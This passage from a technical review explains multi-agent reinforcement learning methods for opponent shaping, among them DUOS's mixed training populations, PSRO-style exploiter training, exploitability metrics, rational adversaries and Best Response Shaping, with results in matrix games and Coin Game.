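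The test players were specific fixed strategies, all within the range of the training pool, which covered every memory-one policy. The agents did not play against a naive learner that updates between games. An agent that remembers only one game could respond to such a learner's current policy, but could not observe how that policy had changed since the last game.

### DUOS trains on copies, naive learners and fixed players

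The first stage of DUOS's training used the mixture described earlier, which gave copies and naive learners 40% of the weight each, and a near-constant cooperator and a near-constant defector 10% each. In each outer update, Lee and colleagues ran 128 meta-episodes against each type, then weighted that type's average gradient by its share of the mixture.

The four types reward different behaviour in the IPD. The near-constant cooperator rewards immediate defection. Patience with the near-constant defector lowers DUOS's score, since DUOS gets 0 instead of 1 whenever it cooperates and the opponent defects. DUOS does better by teaching a naive learner first and exploiting it later, and by cooperating with a copy of itself to the end. It has to distinguish the four types by their moves. A later stage added opponents trained to exploit DUOS, but its average score in the IPD tournament was almost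 as high before that stage as after it.

DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds over the whole run and in 99.8% by the end. By the end, it mostly defected against naive learners. It therefore learned to treat the two kinds of opponent differently, although both started each meta-episode with random policies.

Lee and colleagues also checked for a private convention by pairing copies of DUOS from separate training runs. Cooperation between these copies rose in much the same way. This is good evidence that cooperation did not depend on a signal specific to one run, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar opponents in general, because every run used the same mixture and the same kind of rule.

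#### How copies share the credit

Lee and colleagues trained DUOS in self-play and credited both copies with the average of their two returns. A change in the rule affects both copies, so this average measures how well the rule does against itself. In COALA-PG's pool, by contrast, each shaper has its own parameters and raises its own return while treating the others as fixed.

A version of DUOS trained only on copies of itself, with no naive learners or fixed players, reached full cooperation within 12 episodes in the IPD, Chicken and Stag Hunt, whereas COALA-PG agents trained without naive learners ended up defecting. Shared credit probably helps explain the difference, because it lets training compare joint cooperation directly with joint defection. DUOS also starts every meta-episode with a random policy, so its copies are unlikely to begin in mutual defection, which may have helped.

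In Coin Game, the rule from the mixed population had become an ordinary policy-gradient step. Lee and colleagues suggest that this kind of rule is too limited, because it can only rescale an ordinary step. But the copies-only version, which used the same kind of rule and the same number of outer updates, earned 0.075 per step with its copy, compared with 0.014 for the DUOS that entered the tournament. This kind of rule can therefore support some cooperation, and the training population must be part of the reason DUOS did not learn to cooperate. The rule may still be too limited to shape a different kind of learner.

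DUOS ranked first in self-play, with an average normalised score of 0.97 over four games, ahead of Reciprocator at 0.60. The Coin Game part of that average is misleading because the best entrant's score counted as 1, even though it was only 0.014 per step. Two players who take every coin they can would average zero, and M-FOS agents trained with the self-play schedule, which did not enter the tournament, earned 0.073.

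#### Tests against outsiders

DUOS is the only one of these mixed-population shapers that researchers have tested widely against co-players from outside its training population. Its tournament opponents included M-FOS, SHAPER, LOLA-OM and a naive learner that learned faster than any it had trained against. DUOS exploited the fast learner and mostly cooperated with LOLA-OM, but it earned less than 2 per round against M-FOS and SHAPER.

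The tournament does not show that the mixture caused DUOS's higher average. M-FOS and SHAPER trained only on naive learners, but they also differ from DUOS in what they observe, what they output and how long they trained. A fair comparison would train the same kind of rule on different mixtures, then freeze each version and test it against the same opponents, none of them seen in training. Lee and colleagues trained the copies-only version after seeing the self-play results and did not test it against other methods.

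### Varying the step size

A population can also contain naive learners that differ only in step size. M-FOS trained on a single step size in each matrix game, and so did COALA-PG in the IPD. For DUOS, Lee and colleagues replaced the first stage's single step size of 3 with random ones drawn on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10, so half fell below about 3.2.

The simplified learner from the section on memory shows how much this range covers. It initially cooperates half the time and plays against tit-for-tat with the older payoffs.

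| Step size | Updates needed to pass 90% cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 144 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 1 |

A shaper whose co-players all learn at the same speed can exploit them on a fixed timetable, such as after five updates for a step size of 3. When step sizes range from 1 to 10, any timetable would be too early for some learners and too late for others, so a shaper would earn more by waiting for signs of cooperation. DUOS can do this because it observes how often its co-player cooperated in the last episode. The Good Shepherd's five fixed probabilities can't respond to those signs, so they could only be a compromise between fast and slow learners.

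Training on a wide range of step sizes helps less with learners outside that range, especially slow ones. As noted earlier, a learner with a step size of 25 behaves much like one with a step size of 10. But a learner with a step size of 0.1 would reach only about 74% cooperation in a run of 50 episodes. The best plan against it might be to exploit the cooperation it already offers instead of waiting for more, and training on faster learners would have given a shaper little incentive to learn this.

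Varying the learning speed also does not prepare a shaper for co-players whose updates go in a different direction. Every naive learner in the range follows the gradient of its own return, so all of them learn to cooperate when the shaper's policy makes cooperation profitable. None of them rejects an unfair split, carries momentum from earlier episodes or tries to shape the shaper.

The effect of the varied step sizes on DUOS is unknown. Lee and colleagues introduced them at the same time as the exploiting opponents, so comparing the rule before and after that stage cannot separate their effects. The tournament also included no slow learners, against which DUOS might have shown a benefit.

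## Training against opponents built to exploit the shaper

A mixed population contains only the co-players its designers thought to include, and a shaper may have weaknesses that none of them would reveal. Researchers can look for these weaknesses by freezing the shaper and training a new opponent to exploit it. They can then add that opponent to the training population.

### Policy Space Response Oracles

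The last stage of DUOS's training adapts Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents that learn together often fit their play so closely to one another that they do badly with anyone else. To prevent this, PSRO builds up a set of policies for each player:

1. Each player starts with a single policy that moves at random.
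2. Simulated games give a payoff for every combination of policies found so far.
3. A solver uses these payoffs to assign a probability to each policy. The probabilities may form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by switching to another policy in its set.
4. Each player trains a new policy to earn as much as possible against opponents drawn with these probabilities. The opponents' policies stay fixed, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will do.
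5. The new policies join the sets, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock in their set of policies. The best response is paper, so they add it to the set. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so they next add scissors, which beats paper. The equilibrium is then to play each of the three with probability one third. If the players had trained only against the newest policy, they would have kept cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

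In this example, an opponent could win every round until scissors was added, and after that it could gain no advantage. So progress may not show until the final step. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), notes that the equilibrium can even become easier to exploit from one step to the next before PSRO finishes.

PSRO is less reliable in non-zero-sum games, because these can have several equilibria with different payoffs. A policy trained against one equilibrium may do badly with players who have settled on another. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every policy in the set a minimum probability.

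### How DUOS trains against exploiters

Lee and colleagues started from the rule that DUOS had learned in 800 outer updates on its base mixture of copies, naive learners and near-constant players. They then ran six rounds of the following steps:

1. Freeze the current rule.
2. Train a new exploiter against it with evolution strategies. The exploiter is a small network that picks a memory-one policy for each episode, and its goal is to maximise its own return over the meta-episode.
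3. Measure DUOS's return for every version of the rule so far against every exploiter so far.
4. Use these returns to compute a mixture of exploiters.
5. Train the rule for another 200 outer updates. Copies of DUOS and exploiters drawn from the mixture each get 30% of the weight, naive learners 25% and a set of fixed strategies 15%.

Before each episode, the exploiter receives as input the five probabilities that DUOS will use, its own previous policy, and how much of the meta-episode has passed. It can therefore respond to DUOS's next policy without predicting it, as M-FOS must. It can also choose moves based on how they will affect DUOS's later updates.

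A small example shows how the mixture works. Suppose that exploiter 1 trained against the original rule, and exploiter 2 against the version that had retrained on exploiter 1. DUOS's returns might be:

| | Exploiter 1 | Exploiter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Retrained rule | 2.2 | 1.4 |

If all the weight were on exploiter 2, the original rule would earn 1.8. With 25% on exploiter 1 and 75% on exploiter 2, both rules earn 1.6, and no other mixture makes the higher-earning rule earn less. Lee and colleagues found such mixtures by linear programming. An old exploiter keeps some weight as long as it helps limit what one of the rules earns, which makes DUOS less likely to lose its ability to deal with that exploiter.

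In matching pennies, the exploiter gains whatever DUOS loses. But in the IPD, an exploiter can get a large weight for leaving DUOS with a very low payoff, even if another exploiter earned more for itself.

Standard PSRO produces a mixture of policies, and its convergence results apply to that mixture. Lee and colleagues deployed only the last version of the rule, so those results do not cover it.

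### How to measure exploitability

To measure a rule's exploitability, Lee and colleagues trained a fresh exploiter for 300 iterations, twice as many as during DUOS's training, and calculated

exploitability = W(exploiter) − W(reference strategy),

where W is the average return per round that each earns against the frozen rule. The average covers meta-episodes of 100 episodes and gives early episodes more weight. The reference strategy is even randomisation in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the other games.

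In matching pennies, choosing heads or tails with equal probability averages zero against any opponent, so a player's exploitability is the average amount an exploiter wins per round. For example, a player that shows heads 57% of the time can lose an average of 0.14 per round.

The IPD figure is harder to interpret. Against a player that always defects, no one can earn more than 1 per round. Tit-for-tat loses that point in the first round and earns it in every later one, for a discounted average of 0.96. The constant defector's exploitability is therefore only 0.04, although it misses all the gains from mutual cooperation. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a similar warning about a seven-player game. Agents in that game could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it, which would make them hard to exploit even if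 they didn't play well.

For games that are not zero-sum, *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) instead measures the agent's own return against a best-responding opponent. By this measure, a constant defector would score 1 per round in the IPD and a tit-for-tat player would score 3.

Both measures depend on finding a good opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable its victim is. The exploiters used to test DUOS were also the same kind of network as those it had trained against, and one with a longer memory might have found weaknesses they missed. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) suggests also measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the agent, which a single score after 300 iterations does not show.

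### What changed in DUOS

Lee and colleagues compared each deployed rule with the version from before the six rounds. A margin is DUOS's reward per round minus its opponent's.

| | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | | | |
| Exploitability | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) |
| Tournament score | 0.029 | 0.073 | +0.043 (0.022 to 0.065) |
| Margin over M-FOS | −0.020 | 0.124 | +0.144 (0.057 to 0.231) |
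| Margin over M-FOS-H | −0.199 | 0.026 | +0.225 (0.145 to 0.305) |
| Margin over SHAPER | −0.092 | 0.019 | +0.111 (0.065 to 0.158) |
| **IPD** | | | |
| Exploitability | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) |
| Tournament score | 2.162 | 2.182 | +0.020 (−0.151 to 0.191) |

In matching pennies, exploitability fell in all ten runs, and DUOS went from winning three of its six tournament pairings to winning all six. DUOS had not trained with M-FOS, M-FOS-H or SHAPER, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar shapers. The improvement against SHAPER is better evidence that DUOS had become harder to exploit in general, because SHAPER, unlike M-FOS, is not built much like the exploiters.

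The original rule could still improve at matching pennies because its training had included little pressure to be unpredictable. Self-play provided no training signal, since the two copies' average return is always zero. Of the other opponents, only the naive learners changed their play in response to DUOS, and they did so gradually.

In the IPD, neither change is distinguishable from zero. With only five runs, the interval for the change in exploitability includes both a drop from 0.106 to zero and a rise of about 50%, so exploiter training may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

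Lee and colleagues also tested both versions of the IPD rule in Chicken and Stag Hunt. The score changed by −0.011 in Chicken (interval −0.055 to 0.034) and by 0.178 in Stag Hunt (−0.037 to 0.392), and both intervals include zero. When the Stag Hunt meta-episodes lasted 10 episodes instead of 50, the score rose by 0.136 (0.060 to 0.213). The later training may therefore have helped DUOS coordinate more quickly in a game it had not trained on.

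None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training against the exploiters. The deployed rule was trained for 2,000 outer updates, compared with 800 for the earlier one, and its training population was broader in other ways. The naive learners now had varied step sizes, and the fixed strategies included tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Another new opponent played an almost deterministic policy for 1 to 10 episodes and then became a naive learner.

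Some of these additions could have lowered exploitability even without the exploiters. In matching pennies, for example, a naive learner with a step size of 10 learns to beat a predictable player sooner than one with a step size of 3. A better control would train the original rule for another 1,200 updates on the broader population without the exploiters.

### Why Chicken rewards yielding

In a zero-sum game, a player that reduces what its opponent can win also raises its own worst-case return. In Chicken, limiting the opponent's return can conflict with raising one's own. Against a driver who always goes straight, a player maximizes its own return by swerving, but this gives the other driver a return of 4.

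A rule trained on Chicken outscored the one carried over from the IPD in the tournament without SHAPER, but it was also much easier to exploit.

| | Trained on Chicken | Carried over from the IPD |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 2.105 | 1.810 |
| Exploitability | 0.885 | 0.020 |
| DUOS's reward against M-FOS | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| M-FOS's reward against DUOS | 3.87 | 0.30 |
| Reward with a copy of itself | 2.90 | 2.92 |

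Training on Chicken raised the score by 0.295 (0.218 to 0.371) and exploitability by 0.865 (0.849 to 0.880). The Chicken rule was nearly as exploitable as an agent that always swerves, which would have an exploitability of 1 because an exploiter could earn 4 against it by going straight, while tit-for-tat would earn 3. Against the IPD rule, a trained exploiter earned barely more than tit-for-tat did. Since copies of the IPD rule nearly always swerve with each other, it probably swerves with players who swerve and goes straight against those who don't.

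The Chicken rule became exploitable even though Lee and colleagues trained it the same way as the IPD rule, including the six rounds against exploiters. This is probably because DUOS retrains to increase its own return while the exploiters' weights stay fixed. If an exploiter has learned to go straight whatever happens, DUOS gets the highest return by swerving, which gives the next exploiter even more reason to go straight. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) raises a related concern that in games where both players can gain, agents may learn to cooperate in ways that others can exploit.

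This conflict does not arise in the IPD, because defecting against a defector both punishes the other player and earns 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, DUOS also responds to defection by defecting, but there each punishment causes a crash. That may be worthwhile against an opponent that learns to swerve as a result. But M-FOS kept going straight, so DUOS lost 0.87 per round by refusing to yield.

The conflict does not arise in Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome. Training on Stag Hunt itself raised DUOS's score from 3.415 to 3.667, and exploitability fell slightly, from 0.035 to 0.022.

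### Adversaries that sabotage the game

DUOS's exploiters pursue their own return. An adversary that instead tries to minimise the other player's reward can sabotage the game, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In their example, two players earn a reward by choosing compatible actions, but one player can also choose an action that gives both of them −1 whatever the other does. An adversary in that role will always choose this action, and the other player learns nothing because no response would improve its reward.

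Lauffer and colleagues therefore require each adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to some possible partner. To enforce this, they train the adversary to maximise its own reward with a partner called a manipulator, which they discard after training. The manipulator uses a form of opponent shaping related to LOLA. It differentiates through the adversary's next update to steer the adversary towards a policy that works badly with the victim.

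In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a victim trained in self-play earned a reward of 240 when paired with a copy of itself. A rational adversary cut the pair's reward to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise around the kitchen, while the victim expected clockwise movement. Counterclockwise movement is also a good convention, so the victim could learn something useful from this failure.

Training against such adversaries also made agents more robust in a coin-collecting game where the players could not see each other. The rational adversary searched for policies with which a third agent did well but the victim did badly. An agent trained against it earned a reward of 0.93 in training and at least 0.84 under each of two rational attacks. An agent trained in self-play earned 0.98 with its training partner but only 0.16 under the stronger attack. Ordinary adversarial training, which does not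 require the adversary to be rational, left the agent with a reward of zero.

DUOS's exploiters nearly meet this requirement automatically, since each was trained to maximise its own return against some version of DUOS. But the mixture gives an exploiter more weight the less DUOS earns against it, so it can still favour the more destructive ones.

*ROTATE* (2025) also searches for partners with whom an agent has room to improve. It trains teammates to maximise the agent's regret, which is the return a best response to the teammate would earn minus the agent's own return. If the agent is a frozen shaper, this regret is the generalisation gap. Pure saboteurs, with whom no agent could do well, produce no regret, so the search doesn't favour them.

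### Best Response Shaping

PSRO trains an agent to respond well to a particular opponent. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an agent using how an opponent's best response would change if the agent changed its policy. The opponent, called the detective, is a network that takes information about the agent's policy as input and learns to approximate the best response to that policy.

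Aghajohari and colleagues train the detective on varied policies by saving earlier versions of the agent and adding random noise to their parameters. In Coin Game, the detective gets its information by simulating play against the agent. For each action it could take next, it plays out the next few steps, moving at random after that first action, and records its average return.

The agent then follows the gradient

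E[R × Σ (∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log d(b | π, s))].

Here R is the agent's return, a is its move, b is the detective's move, s is the state of the game, and π and d are the agent's and detective's policies. The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. The second, which has no equivalent in PSRO, accounts for the detective's reaction to a change in π. In Chicken, this second term would reward going straight, because the detective would respond by swerving.

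Two agents that had both learned to do this would crash, and Aghajohari and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. In the IPD with exact returns, their agent learned an extortion policy, much as M-FOS did when its co-player adapted to each new policy before playing. In Coin Game, the agent exploited its opponent's willingness to give in and did not cooperate with copies of itself. To prevent this, they added self-play training in which both copies change together. They prove that, in symmetric games, this is equivalent to sharing rewards. With self-play, the agents learned tit-for-tat in a six-round IPD.

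The researchers estimated a best response in Coin Game with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations against the frozen agent before each move. The search cooperated fully with Best Response Shaping agents, but it sometimes took coins from agents trained with POLA and earned more than it could have by always cooperating. When playing copies of themselves, Best Response Shaping agents earned 0.33 and POLA agents earned 0.23, compared with 0.34 for full cooperation. POLA agents lost less to an opponent that always defects, scoring −0.03 compared with −0.11 for Best Response Shaping agents.

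Like the Good Shepherd, the trained agent keeps the same policy in every episode. The detective always adapts to the agent's current policy, so the agent cannot learn to profit from an opponent's delay in adapting. According to the theory of commitment, the agent's cooperation should therefore carry over to fast and slow learners, provided they eventually find a best response. The experiments did not test this, because the agent's opponents were fixed strategies, trained agents and tree search, none of which learned from one episode to the next.

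### Open-ended generation of opponents

Opponents can also be useful in training without being designed to beat a particular agent. Jing, Li and colleagues, in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, generate opponents that differ in strength and style. In each of 25 iterations, a population of six policies trains by playing one another, and a copy of the strongest replaces the weakest. Besides its reward in the game, each policy receives a bonus for being recognisable:

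log q(k | hₜ) − log q(k | hₜ₋₁),

where q is a classifier's estimate of the probability that policy k produced the observations and actions h so far. A policy therefore gains by doing something that the other policies would not do.

Jing and colleagues rank the resulting 150 policies by how much each earns against a best response and pick 30 at equal intervals, so that the set includes both weak and strong opponents. They then train several opponent-modelling methods, which try to recognise an opponent from its behaviour and respond well to it.

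The tests used a chase game, a foraging game and Overcooked, with opponents that were not in the training set and changed every 10 episodes. Methods trained on the generated opponents generally did better than those trained on 30 hand-written or 30 self-play opponents. Leaving out either the strength objective or the style bonus generally made the results worse.

The choice of training opponents was not enough on its own to ensure good performance against new ones. Several existing methods beat a baseline in training but often did worse than it against new opponents. The baseline imitated good responses without modelling the opponent. Jing and colleagues' method, a transformer that reads part of the opponent's previous episode, beat the baseline both in training and against new opponents.

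The opponents in these tests changed on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the agent played, so a shaper could not have influenced how they changed. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that each generated policy stays fixed and that agents trained this way may have trouble with opponents that keep learning.

### New policies and new learning rules

Most of these methods therefore add variety to a co-player's policy without adding variety to how it learns.

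| Method | What it generates | New learning rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PSRO | Best responses to mixtures of earlier policies | No |
| DUOS's exploiters in matrix games | Networks that choose a new policy before every episode | Yes, one per round |
| Rational adversaries | Policies that suit some partner but not the victim | No |
| *ROTATE* | Teammates with whom the agent has room to improve | No |
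| Best Response Shaping | A detective that adapts to the agent's current policy | One, an approximate best response |
| Open-ended opponent modelling | Fixed policies that differ in strength and style | No |

Each of DUOS's exploiters counts as a learning rule here because it turns the two players' current policies into its own next policy, even though it does not follow a gradient during play. Every round of training produces another such function, but all of them are trained to earn as much as possible from DUOS. That objective doesn't favor a co-player that learns very slowly, or one that gives up its own reward to punish an unfair split.
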